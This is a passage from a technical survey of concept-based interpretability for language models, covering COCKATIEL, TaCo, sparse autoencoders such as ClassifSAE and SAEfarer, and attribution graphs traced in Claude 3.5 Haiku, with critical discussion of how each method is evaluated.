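The way concepts were matched to aspects favours COCKATIEL in this comparison. For each aspect, Jourdan and colleagues picked the concept with the highest F1 on the whole annotated dataset and reported that same F1. The best of 20 candidates will score higher on the data used to select it than on new data. ConRAT had only five candidates, because Antognini and Faltings had discarded five of the original ten for overlapping too much. Choosing COCKATIEL's concepts on half of the reviews and scoring them on the other half would have removed this bias.

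The two methods also highlighted different amounts of text. The table treats COCKATIEL with 20 concepts as equivalent to ConRAT with passages of 20 words. ConRAT's precision and recall for taste imply that the annotators marked about 33 words per review. Given that count, COCKATIEL's precision and recall imply that it highlighted about 68 words, more than three times ConRAT's 20.

This matters even more in a second comparison, where COCKATIEL with ten concepts had an average F1 of 45.5 and ConRAT with ten-word passages had 23.8. A ten-word passage can cover at most about 30% of a 33-word description, so ConRAT could not have had high recall on taste. Most of the extra gap comes from a change in ConRAT's passage length, and COCKATIEL had no equivalent change.

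COCKATIEL still does much better than highlighting every word would. The reviews average 184 words, so marking every word would give an F1 of about 31 for taste and 16 for palate, while COCKATIEL reached 48.4 and 32.4. Its concepts therefore correspond to these aspects to some extent. It is less clear whether its extraction is better than ConRAT's, because the underlying models also differ. COCKATIEL explained a pretrained RoBERTa with 95.2% accuracy, while ConRAT used a smaller recurrent network with 91.4% accuracy.

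Jourdan and colleagues point out that this test does not measure how important the concepts are to the model. A concept could match the passages about palate and still have a Sobol index near zero. The scores are therefore evidence that the concepts are understandable, but faithfulness needed a separate test.

### Deletion and insertion curves

That test used film reviews from IMDB. A deletion curve shows a model's output as its concepts are removed one at a time, starting with the most important. An insertion curve shows the output as the concepts are added back in the same order, starting from none. If the importance scores are right, the output should fall quickly on the first curve and rise quickly on the second.

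Jourdan and colleagues ran both tests on ten sets of 10,000 reviews. Ordering the concepts by Sobol index gave better curves than a random order, and much better curves than the reverse order. The index therefore ranks the concepts meaningfully. But all three orders use the same concepts, so the test can't show whether NMF found the right ones. The toy review at (2, 2, 2) illustrates the problem:

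| Concepts | Score with both | More important one removed | Less important one removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting and plot | 2 | −1 | 1 | −2 |
| Mixed pair | 2 | −0.33 | 0.33 | −2 |

With either pair, removing the more important concept first lowers the score faster than removing the other one first. A deletion curve would therefore support the Sobol ranking in both cases, and a reader couldn't tell which pair to believe.

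One can also use the curves to compare different sets of concepts, as *FACE* (Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues, 2025) did for image classifiers. A higher deletion score means a faster loss of accuracy. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, FACE scored 0.891 with one network, compared with 0.752 for CRAFT. Comparing sets of concepts is more informative than changing the order, but it favours methods that concentrate the evidence for a label in a few concepts. A single concept for "positive review" would score well, as it would on Yeh and colleagues' completeness score. FACE's importance scores were the most concentrated of the three methods compared.

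### When the factorisation changes the prediction

All of COCKATIEL's scores come from $UW^{\top}$, which only approximates the activations. Bhusal and colleagues showed that even a close approximation can change a classifier's output if the error lies in a direction the output layer is sensitive to. They took images that a network had classified correctly and replaced the activations with CRAFT's reconstruction, and accuracy for the class "train" fell from 100% to 40%. An explanation based on these concepts would describe a computation that often gives a different answer from the model's.

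FACE addresses this by adding a second term to the objective:

$$\min_{U \ge 0,\; W \ge 0} \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert A - U W^{\top} \rVert_F^2 + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}(p \,\Vert\, q)$$

Here $p$ contains the model's label probabilities for the original activations, and $q$ contains those for the reconstruction. The KL divergence is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as they differ more, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. In the same test, FACE preserved the correct label for every image. A small $\lambda$ was enough to improve the deletion and insertion scores, but a very large one made them much worse on two of the three datasets. The scores also improved as the number of concepts rose from five to 25, then levelled off.

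Jourdan and colleagues don't report how often RoBERTa's prediction stays the same after the factorisation. A choice between two labels may be more robust than one between a thousand, but the predicted label of a borderline review could still change. This would be easy to check, and FACE's second term could be added if needed. But Bhusal and colleagues tested FACE only on convolutional image networks, and left open whether the term makes the concepts harder for people to understand.

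A more basic problem is that COCKATIEL requires non-negative activations. RoBERTa's activations can be negative, so Jourdan and colleagues added a ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to the classification head and fine-tuned the model. They describe the method as applicable after training and without a new model, which is true only if the classifier already has a layer with non-negative activations. Otherwise, users have to modify the classifier first, and the explanation describes the modified version.

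Comparisons of COCKATIEL with other ways of extracting concepts from text classifiers remain limited. *Unveiling Decision-Making in LLMs for Text Classification* (Le Bail, Dentan and colleagues, 2025) discusses COCKATIEL but leaves it out of its benchmark, which measures how strongly concepts affect predictions and how coherent the concepts are. The paper also measures each concept's effect on only the texts where it occurs. This matters for deletion tests because a rare concept will have a small average effect even if it decides the label whenever it occurs. *ConSim* (2025) includes NMF in a comparison based on simulatability, which Jourdan and colleagues had left for future work, but it factors the activations once for the whole task rather than once per class.

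### Gender in an occupation classifier

The most developed use of COCKATIEL's approach concerns bias. In her doctoral thesis, *L'équité dans le traitement automatique des langues*, Jourdan (2024) found that standard fairness measures gave inconsistent results, especially on small datasets, and turned to explanations for a fuller picture. In *TaCo*, Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues (2023) applied the approach to Bios, a collection of about 440,000 short biographies labelled with gender and one of 28 occupations. They wanted to remove gender information from the last layer of an occupation classifier.

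The biographies still contain information about gender after pronouns are deleted and first names replaced. A RoBERTa model trained to predict gender was right 99% of the time on the original texts and still about 90% of the time on the neutral versions. Some of this information comes from the occupations, which alone can predict gender with 62% accuracy.

TaCo factors the activations for all occupations together into 20 concepts. It replaces NMF with methods that allow negative values, so it doesn't need an added ReLU. It computes two Sobol indices per concept, one for the occupation classifier and one for a separate network trained to predict gender from the same activations. The table shows three concepts found in RoBERTa with singular value decomposition (SVD), a method closely related to PCA. TaCo identified what they contained by deleting words, as COCKATIEL does.

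| Concept | Importance for gender | Importance for occupation | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32% | 5% | explicit indicators such as "she" and "his" |
| 8 | 16% | 12% | occupations with a gender imbalance, such as dietitian |
| 19 | 12% | 33% | professors |

TaCo removes the concepts with the highest ratio of gender importance to occupation importance and retrains the output classifier on the rest. With SVD or PCA, this made it much harder for a small neural network to predict gender and reduced occupation accuracy only slightly. After LEACE was applied, linear classifiers predicted gender poorly, but the neural network could still recover much of the gender information.

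PCA gave slightly better results than SVD, but the researchers couldn't make sense of its concepts when they traced them back to words. A user who wants to know what is being removed may therefore have to accept somewhat less effective removal. The table also shows that removal is bound to be incomplete, since concept 8 is useful for both predictions and even the concept for professors has an importance of 12% for gender. Jourdan, Béthune and colleagues claim that no model can recover the removed information, but this is true only of information that the remaining concepts don't also contain.

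The two importance scores also describe different networks. Concept 1 is very important to the network trained to predict gender, but its importance of 5% for occupation suggests that the occupation classifier hardly used pronouns. Removing concept 1 makes gender harder to predict from the activations, but may barely change how the occupation classifier treats men and women. Removing concept 8 is more likely to change that treatment, but would also reduce accuracy more.

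## Sparse autoencoders: explaining text classifiers by learned features

COCKATIEL typically describes a classifier's last layer with about 20 concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) also breaks a hidden representation into a sum of concepts, but it can learn thousands of them, more than the representation has dimensions. SAEs come from research on generative models, where their features are also used to build attribution graphs. Their use on text classifiers is more recent.

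### Why single neurons make poor concepts

A single neuron, meaning one number in a hidden representation, often responds to several unrelated things, so treating each neuron as one concept, the simplest way to extract concepts, works poorly. This problem is known as polysemanticity, and the usual explanation is superposition. A layer with 768 neurons can represent far more than 768 concepts if each concept has its own direction and any one text contains only a few of them. That many directions can't all be at right angles to each other, and each neuron contributes to many concepts.

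Suppose a layer has two neurons but represents three subjects: basketball as the direction (1, 0), diplomacy as (0, 1) and software as (0.6, 0.8). An article about basketball might have the representation (2, 0), and one about software (1.2, 1.6). The first neuron is active for both articles, so it can't represent only basketball.

An SAE tries to recover the three directions. Its encoder turns the hidden representation $h$ into a longer list of activations $z$, and its decoder rebuilds $h$ from them:

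$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

TopK keeps the $k$ largest values and sets the others to zero. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts the weights to minimise the squared error $\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2$, often with an extra term that revives features that have stopped activating. Older SAEs have no fixed $k$. They set negative values to zero, and their training loss includes a penalty on the sum of the activations, which pushes most of them to zero.

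In the two-neuron example, let the encoder use the three directions as its weights, with no biases and $k = 1$. The value TopK keeps is in bold.

| Article about | Representation | Basketball | Diplomacy | Software | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| basketball | (2, 0) | **2** | 0 | 1.2 | (2, 0) |
| diplomacy | (0, 3) | 0 | **3** | 2.4 | (0, 3) |
| software | (1.2, 1.6) | 1.2 | 1.6 | **2** | (1.2, 1.6) |
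| basketball and diplomacy | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | **1.4** | (0.84, 1.12) |

The SAE reconstructs the first three articles perfectly and gives each the right feature. It represents the fourth, perhaps a report on a friendly match between rival countries, as an article about software, with a squared error of only 0.04, or 2% of the representation's squared length. Real SAEs keep more than one feature per text, but they are also trained to reconstruct representations accurately with few features, and these features don't have to match the concepts a person would find in the text.

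### Tying features to a label

An ordinary SAE tries to reconstruct everything in a representation, including information that has nothing to do with the label. Le Bail and colleagues adapted it for classifiers in a method called ClassifSAE, which adds two terms to the loss:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lambda_1 \mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}} + \lambda_2 \mathcal{L}_{\text{class}} + \lambda_3 \mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$$

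For $\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}$, they train a linear classifier together with the SAE to predict the language model's output labels, including the wrong ones, from only a small subset of the features. This pushes information relevant to the label into the subset, while the other features help with the reconstruction. Only the features in the subset count as extracted concepts.

The term $\mathcal{L}_{\text{sparse}}$ discourages features that activate on too many texts. Le Bail and colleagues set the limit at 10%, so in a batch of 500 texts, each feature can activate on 50 without a penalty. If it activates on 80, the loss includes its 30 weakest activations. Without this term, some features activated on a very large share of the texts and were highly correlated with each other.

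ClassifSAE uses the hidden representation of one token per text, which is [CLS] for BERT-style models and the last token before the label for generative ones. It assigns each feature to the class whose texts activate it most on average. This assignment is based only on correlation, so Le Bail and colleagues also tested the effect of removing a feature.

They used seven models, from BERT with 110 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with eight billion, and four datasets: news articles sorted into four topics (AG News), film reviews, and two sets of tweets, one labelled for sentiment and the other for offensive language. They fine-tuned five of the models. For Mistral and Llama, they left the weights unchanged and instead learned a set of input vectors that made each model do the task.

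Each method had to find 20 concepts, and Le Bail and colleagues measured three properties:

- Recovery is the percentage of predictions that stay the same when the reconstruction replaces the original representation.
- Label flips are the percentage of predictions that change when a concept's activation is set to zero, counting only texts where the concept is active.
- ConceptSim is the average similarity between texts that strongly activate the same concept, according to a separate sentence encoder. After standardisation, 0 corresponds to the average pair of texts in the dataset.

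The first two of the four baselines were an ordinary SAE and independent component analysis (ICA), which looks for directions that vary as independently as possible. The third was the completeness-based method of Yeh and colleagues, listed as ConceptSHAP. The fourth, HI-Concept, extends ConceptSHAP with a training term that rewards concepts whose removal changes predictions. The table averages the published figures over the seven models.

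| Method | Recovery (%) | Label flips (%) | ConceptSim | Texts activating a concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICA | 98.2 | 3.1 | 0.02 | 100 |
| ConceptSHAP | 94.8 | 3.4 | 0.28 | 32 |
| HI-Concept | 99.2 | 21.0 | 0.12 | 51 |
| Ordinary SAE | 94.9 | 6.9 | 0.19 | 30 |
| ClassifSAE | 96.9 | 13.4 | 0.41 | 9 |

HI-Concept's concepts had the largest effect on predictions for six of the seven models. The exception was Llama, where HI-Concept's concepts flipped 7.3% of labels and ClassifSAE's flipped 17.6%. ClassifSAE had the most coherent concepts, and Le Bail and colleagues conclude that influence trades off against interpretability.

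Each method does best on the measure its own training favours, though. HI-Concept's training directly rewards an approximation of label flips, and ClassifSAE's limit on activations probably helps its ConceptSim score. Each topic makes up a quarter of the AG News articles, so a concept active on half of the articles has to cover at least two topics, and its texts can't be very similar. A concept restricted to 10% of the articles can reach a high score much more easily.

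In the detailed results of Le Bail and colleagues, another method had a higher ConceptSim than ClassifSAE in six of the 28 combinations of model and dataset, although they write that ClassifSAE scored highest in all of them. Three of the six involve film reviews, where the methods' scores barely differ. With BERT, the unstandardised scores on these reviews ranged only from 0.299 for ICA to 0.310 for the ordinary SAE.

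Ablating the two additions separately gave clearer evidence that they work. With Pythia-1B on AG News, the joint classifier increased the concepts' effect on predictions, and the activation limit increased ConceptSim. ClassifSAE also trains faster than HI-Concept (14 minutes compared with 84 for Llama on AG News) because it doesn't need to run the language model during training.

One example shows how the features could help with debugging. An AG News article reported that Lithuania had beaten the United States at Olympic basketball. Its label was "Sports", but Pythia-1B predicted "World". Three ClassifSAE features were active, two associated with sports and one with world news. Le Bail and colleagues used Integrated Gradients to score each word's contribution to each feature, and found that "(AFP) AFP", the name of a news agency, had strongly activated the world news feature. They conclude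 that this feature caused the mistake.

This explanation is plausible and useful, since a classifier shouldn't decide the topic by the news agency. But it relies on attribution scores and activation strength. Deleting the agency's name, or setting the feature to zero, would show whether the label depended on the agency.

### Searching for the causes of errors

*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) presents SAEfarer, a tool that ranks features by their relation to a classifier's predictions and errors, since an analyst can't read thousands of them. The paper's example is a BERT model trained on AG News, with an SAE that has 6,144 features, up to eight of which can be active for each token. Unlike ClassifSAE, this SAE covers every token of an article, so an analyst can trace a feature directly to a word.

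Suppose the analyst wants to know why the model labels some science and technology articles as business. For each feature, SAEfarer calculates what percentage of the articles that activate it are errors of this kind. If 200 articles activate a feature and 30 of them are science and technology articles labelled "Business", the feature scores 15%. The analyst can also rank features by all errors or by wrong predictions of one label.

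A separate view shows one feature in detail, with article excerpts in which the activating words are marked, a table of those articles' predicted and true labels, and a chart of how the predicted probabilities change with the strength of the activation. The analyst can also type a new text to see whether it activates the feature. One feature responded to sports statistics, and the model gave "Sports" a high probability whether the activation was weak or strong.

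These rankings can mislead when a feature activates rarely. A feature that activates on only two articles, one of them an error, would score 50% and rank above the feature with 30 errors. SAEfarer shows how often each feature activates, which helps users spot such cases. The rankings also count weak and strong activations equally, although weak ones are often less specific. One feature activated most strongly on text about nuclear weapons and more weakly on text about international conflict in general. Another activated most strongly on mentions of the space shuttle, but also weakly on the verb "shuttled".

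Kerrigan and colleagues tried the tool with five PhD students who worked on interpretability. The students found the rankings helpful, but several wanted to see whole articles because they couldn't tell from a short excerpt whether the model had made a mistake or the article had the wrong label. They also had trouble reproducing some activations, because a feature can depend on words outside the excerpt. Some doubted the quality of the SAE.

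Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge that the rankings show correlations, not causes. A feature for sports statistics will accompany correct "Sports" predictions even if the classifier relies entirely on other words in the same articles. SAEfarer is therefore more useful for suggesting explanations than for confirming them.

### Different features from the same data

Explanations of this kind are easier to trust if another SAE trained on the same model would find the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by changing only the random seed, which sets the SAE's initial weights. They paired each feature in one SAE with a feature in the other to maximise the average cosine similarity, matching once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights. A feature counted as shared if both matchings gave it the same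 counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

By this definition, two SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features each, shared only 42% of their features. Two SAEs trained on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical SAE still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Many of these unshared features were hard to interpret, but some were very specific. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its closest counterpart in another SAE had a similarity of only 0.10. A single SAE can therefore miss features that a user would find meaningful. Paulo and Belrose conclude that SAE features are a useful way to divide up a model's representations but not a complete list of what the model uses.

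Larger SAEs shared fewer features across seeds, and longer training increased the overlap. SAEs with the older sparsity penalty were more stable than TopK ones. ClassifSAE and SAEfarer both use TopK, and Le Bail and colleagues trained with only one seed. Their SAEs are much smaller, with 1,536 features for BERT, so their features should be more likely to reappear. But one would need to repeat the training to know whether the 20 concepts, or the feature blamed for the basketball error, would appear again.

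Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) give a more reassuring account in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 and found that each feature reappeared, on average, in about 75% of the other 95. This figure isn't directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's because the SAEs were smaller and only the decoder weights had to match. Most features were either stable, appearing in nearly every SAE, or unstable, appearing in almost none.

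Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's next-token predictions far more than removing the unstable ones, even though Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features to compensate for their lower frequency.

They also found that unstable features from different seeds occupy similar regions of the vector space. For example, one SAE might learn the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another (2, 2, −1)/3, (2, −1, 2)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3. No direction in one set matches a direction in the other, since the highest cosine similarity is 0.67. But both sets span the same three-dimensional space, so removing either set would delete the same information. Explanations based on the whole group could therefore agree between the two SAEs even though explanations based on single features would differ.

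As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates and built a new SAE from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, this SAE reconstructed the representations almost as well as an ordinary one. Other proposed remedies include tying features to patterns in the data and training on text the model generated.

Discarding unstable features could make classifiers harder to explain. Unstable features tend to respond to punctuation, capital letters and fragments of words. Their descriptions mentioned a "substring" 39% of the time, compared with 11% for stable features. The feature that responded to "(AFP) AFP" is of this general type. Such features may have little effect on GPT-2's average prediction, but they are often what an analyst is looking for when a classifier relies on a superficial cue.

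### Interpretable features in untrained models

Another check is to apply an SAE to a model that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, compared trained Pythia models with versions whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. They had Llama 3.1 70B describe 100 features from each SAE, then use each description to judge whether marked tokens in texts activated the feature.

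In many settings, the features of random models scored about as well as those of trained models. The gap narrowed as model size increased. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave a trained model a new random vector each time a token occurred, so tokens no longer had consistent representations. Scores for this control were close to chance.

A network with random weights can pass on information about its input. If the word "shuttle" always enters as the same vector, its representation will remain recognisable after several random layers, and an SAE can learn a feature for it. Describing that feature as "the word shuttle" would be accurate and easy to verify, although the network has learned nothing about space travel.

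Heap and colleagues did find a difference between trained and random models in how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In trained models, the spread increased in later layers, which suggests more abstract features, while in random models features stayed tied to one or a few tokens. They argue that a high average score for the descriptions can't establish that the concepts were learned, and that studies should routinely include a random model for comparison. Because of this difference in spread, they don't claim that SAEs fail to find learned concepts in trained models.

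The same caution applies to ConceptSim, which depends on how similar the activating texts are. A feature tied to one word could score well if texts with that word tend to share a subject. Label flips are better evidence that a classifier uses a feature.

On that measure, an ordinary SAE was not always better than ICA, a much simpler method. In Le Bail and colleagues' results for BERT, the label flip rate was 2.0% for the SAE and 2.5% for ICA, and ICA was also ahead with Pythia-410M. This was despite a comparison that favoured the SAE, whose flips were counted only on texts where a feature was active, while ICA's components are active on every text. With the three largest models, the SAE did much better, with 9% to 16% compared with 3% to 4% for ICA.

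If the user already has a concept in mind and can supply examples, a concept vector may be a better choice than either. Li and colleagues' single TCAV example tentatively supports this.

### Certifying the reconstruction

Any explanation in terms of SAE features also assumes that the features preserve what the model needs for its predictions. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, derived a mathematical guarantee for this. They replace the hidden representation at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction and let the remaining layers run as usual. They then use the resulting model, which they call a proxy, to set an upper limit on the original model's average loss on new text:

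$$R(M) \le R(h_G) + \epsilon + \Delta\,\eta$$

$R(M)$ is the original model's loss, measured in bits per token. $R(h_G)$ is the loss of a proxy that may use only $G$, the pool of features that were active on a separate calibration text. $\epsilon$ is the average absolute difference in loss between the original model and the proxy with all its features. The last term covers new texts that need a feature outside the pool, where $\eta$ is the share of such texts and $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference in loss on any one of them.

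Loss normally has no upper limit, because a model can give the correct word a probability close to zero. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal therefore average the model's probabilities with those of a uniform guess, which makes $\Delta$ about 17 bits for Llama 3 8B. They estimate the three terms from $N$ new texts and add a margin for sampling error that shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{N}$.

The resulting limit holds with at least 95% probability if the texts are independent samples from the distribution of interest and the model, the SAE and the pool were fixed beforehand. It counts as informative if it is below the loss of a uniform guess, which is 16.97 bits for Llama. The table shows four of the eight Llama layers tested, with the limit that would remain if $N$ were infinite.

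| Layer | Proxy loss | Loss difference $\epsilon$ | Pool term $\Delta\eta$ | Limit | Same most likely token (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.71 | 10.42 | 0.15 | 26.29 | 0.8 |
| 16 | 10.72 | 5.45 | 0.88 | 17.05 | 18.1 |
| 20 | 8.73 | 3.45 | 0.34 | 12.52 | 36.2 |
| 30 | 6.21 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 7.17 | 67.0 |

With 10,000 texts, the sampling margin for layer 30 adds 0.75 bits, which brings the limit to 7.92 bits. Layers 20, 24, 28 and 30 reached an informative limit, but layers 4, 8, 12 and 16 could not have reached one with any amount of data. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also obtained informative limits for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B in their main tests, and GPT-2 Small's results varied much less between layers. On sequences of random tokens, the limits were uninformative for all three models.

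The standard for an informative limit is low enough that layer 20 meets it, even though the proxy's most likely next token differs from the original model's almost two thirds of the time. The original model's loss is only 5.3 bits, and testing it directly gives a much tighter limit of about 5.5 bits. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal accept the looser limit because a direct test would give no information about the SAE. The separate terms are probably more useful to an analyst than the pass or fail result, since they show how much the reconstruction distorts the model at each layer.

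Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal make clear that the guarantee also doesn't cover the meaning of individual features or their causal role. Two SAEs with different features could both pass if their reconstructions were equally accurate, so the certificate gives no reason to believe one set of features over the other.

Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal certified only models that predict the next token. For text classifiers, Le Bail and colleagues directly counted how often the reconstruction preserves the label. ClassifSAE's reconstructions preserved it 96.9% of the time on average, so for about one prediction in 32, its features produce a different label from the one they are supposed to explain. A tool could detect these cases by running the classifier on the reconstruction before displaying an explanation.

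## Attribution graphs: explaining a generated word by a chain of features

The methods described so far explain a prediction by the concepts in one layer at a time. This suits a classifier, whose last layer feeds directly into the label, but a generated word may depend on an intermediate result that the model computes in one layer and uses in a later one. In March 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a way to trace such steps. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes how to build an attribution graph, which links the words of a prompt to learned features, the features to each other, and the features to the next word. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applies the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024.

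### Replacing neurons with features

Each layer of a generative model contains self-attention and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a block of neurons that processes each token position separately. Both add their output to the token's hidden representation. A sparse autoencoder can break that representation into features, but it doesn't show how the MLP turned earlier features into later ones. A transcoder does, because it is trained to compute the MLP's output from its input using a few active features.

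Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the hidden representation at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ contains the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ approximates the MLP's output. JumpReLU sets activations below a threshold to zero. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty.

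The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features, of which 235 were active per token on average, and a normalised reconstruction error of 21.7%. For an 18-layer research model, the figures were 10 million features, 88 active per token and 11.5%.

The connections across layers make the graphs shorter. Models often strengthen the same information over many layers, and a separate transcoder for each layer represents this as a chain of near-duplicates. On a prompt that asks for Copenhagen's country by analogy with Zagreb and Croatia, separate transcoders produced a path of seven consecutive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version merged into the first layer. The merged path is easier to read but can hide real steps. For example, the graph from separate transcoders showed the Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforcing each other, but the cross-layer graph didn't.

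### From a replacement model to a graph

Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. The 18-layer model and its replacement had the same most likely next token on 50% of test prompts. The test covered only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, which left out the easiest cases.

A model that so often produces a different word can't explain why the original produced its word. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt. They measure the difference between each MLP's real output and its reconstruction, and add it back as a fixed error term. They also freeze the attention patterns, which determine how much each position draws on the others, and the denominators that normalise the hidden representations. The local model's output then matches the original's exactly on this prompt. The error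 terms guarantee this match, so it isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

With these quantities frozen, features affect each other's inputs linearly. The effect of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}, \qquad w_{s \to t} = \sum_{\ell} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J_{\ell}\, e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\ell}$ is the vector it adds at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ is the direction to which $t$ responds. The matrix $J_{\ell}$ carries the vector through the frozen attention heads and the direct connections between layers. The effects on a feature add up to its input before the threshold, and the same formula gives effects on the logit of the generated word. Error terms appear in the graph as nodes with outgoing edges only, since nothing explains where they come from.

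A toy graph with invented numbers shows how to read such effects. The model is prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the answer is "Austin".

| From | To | Effect | Share of incoming effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Dallas" | Texas feature | 3 | 75% |
| error node | Texas feature | 1 | 25% |
| "Dallas" | "Austin" logit | 1 | 10% |
| "capital" | "Austin" logit | 5 | 50% |
| Texas feature | "Austin" logit | 4 | 40% |

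"Dallas" has a direct share of 10% in the logit and another 40% × 75% = 30% by way of the Texas feature, so its total influence is 40%. "Capital" has 50% and the error node has 40% × 25% = 10%. For a large graph, one puts the shares into a matrix $N$ and adds up paths of every length:

$$B = N + N^2 + N^3 + \dots = (I - N)^{-1} - I$$

The shares use absolute values, so influence measures how much a node matters but not whether it makes the word more or less likely.

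Attribution graphs can have millions of edges even for short prompts, so Ameisen and colleagues prune them. By default, they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output and then remove the weakest edges between them. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and one edge in 500. For one prompt that asked for an acronym, the default setting left 55 nodes, while a looser one left 236. A researcher then names each feature based on the texts that activate it and the words it promotes, and groups features with similar roles by hand.

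### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey and colleagues gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then named the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised the answer from similar sentences.

The graph contains evidence of both. Features for Dallas activate a group of Texas features, and features for the word "capital" activate a group that promotes the names of capitals. Together, these two groups activate features that promote "Austin", and they also directly raise the logit of "Austin". Dallas features also connect directly to Austin features, bypassing the Texas features.

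The team then tested these paths in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the group that promotes capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing that group instead led to answers that weren't capitals.

In the most informative test, they replaced "Dallas" with "Oakland" in the prompt and found a group of California features where the Texas features had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the Texas features and activated the California ones. Haiku answered "Sacramento", the capital of California.

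This is stronger evidence than removing a LACOAT cluster, which could change a label merely by erasing sentiment in general. Here the proposed mechanism predicts one particular word out of the whole vocabulary, which a general disturbance would be very unlikely to produce. Lindsey and colleagues had also fixed the features' names and groups before measuring the effects.

The swap doesn't show how much of the original answer depended on Texas, partly because the researchers choose how strongly to intervene. Setting features to zero often isn't enough to change the output, so they set them to negative multiples of their activations. In the toy graph, setting the Texas feature to zero lowers the logit from 10 to 6, while reversing the sign of its activation lowers it to 2. Replacing Texas with a place that wasn't a US state sometimes required activating the new features more strongly, which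 Lindsey and colleagues interpret as a sign that those features fit less naturally into the mechanism.

### What a word heatmap would leave out

A word heatmap for the same prompt could shade "Dallas" and "capital", but not "Texas", which isn't in the prompt. In the toy graph, adding up the paths that start at each word gives 40% for "Dallas" and 50% for "capital". Suppose another model has memorised the answer and has no Texas feature. In that model, "Dallas" contributes 4 directly to the logit, "capital" contributes 5 and an error node contributes 1. The word scores are the same, so the heatmap can't distinguish a model that uses a Texas feature from one that doesn't.

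Changing "Dallas" to "Oakland" in the prompt might not distinguish the two models either, since the model that memorised the Dallas answer could have memorised the Oakland answer too. Intervening on the Texas feature would distinguish them.

Haiku also uses concepts absent from the prompt when it writes rhymes. Given a line that ended in "grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the second line began. Suppressing these features and activating one for "green" changed the probability of the final word, but only when they intervened at the line break. They found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

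Other papers use "attribution graph" for a graph whose nodes are tokens. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) connect each generated token to the prompt and the tokens generated before it. They compute the edges with an ordinary token attribution method, set negative scores to zero and scale the scores for each generated token so they add up to one. They then add up the paths with the same formula as Ameisen and colleagues. This improved the faithfulness of the prompt scores by up to 40% on average, compared with counting only the prompt's direct effects.

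Such a graph could include "Texas" if a model wrote "Dallas is in Texas" before answering. For a one-word answer like Haiku's, the method gives the same result as ordinary token attribution.

### How well the graphs predict interventions

Some of the agreement between graphs and interventions is unavoidable. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the attention patterns during their tests, so one feature's direct effect on another is nearly certain to match the graph. The informative results are the later effects, such as a change in the generated word. The researchers also usually pick the range of layers where an intervention has the largest effect, which makes success more likely.

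For a broader test, they ablated every feature in the graphs for 20 prompts and measured how much the activations of later features changed. These changes had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence between features shown in the graphs. So the graphs are a fairly good guide to which features affect later ones, at least over the short range of layers used for each ablation.

They also made the same changes in the local replacement model and in the original model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the similarity fell considerably over further layers. Long chains of features therefore need more checking than short ones.

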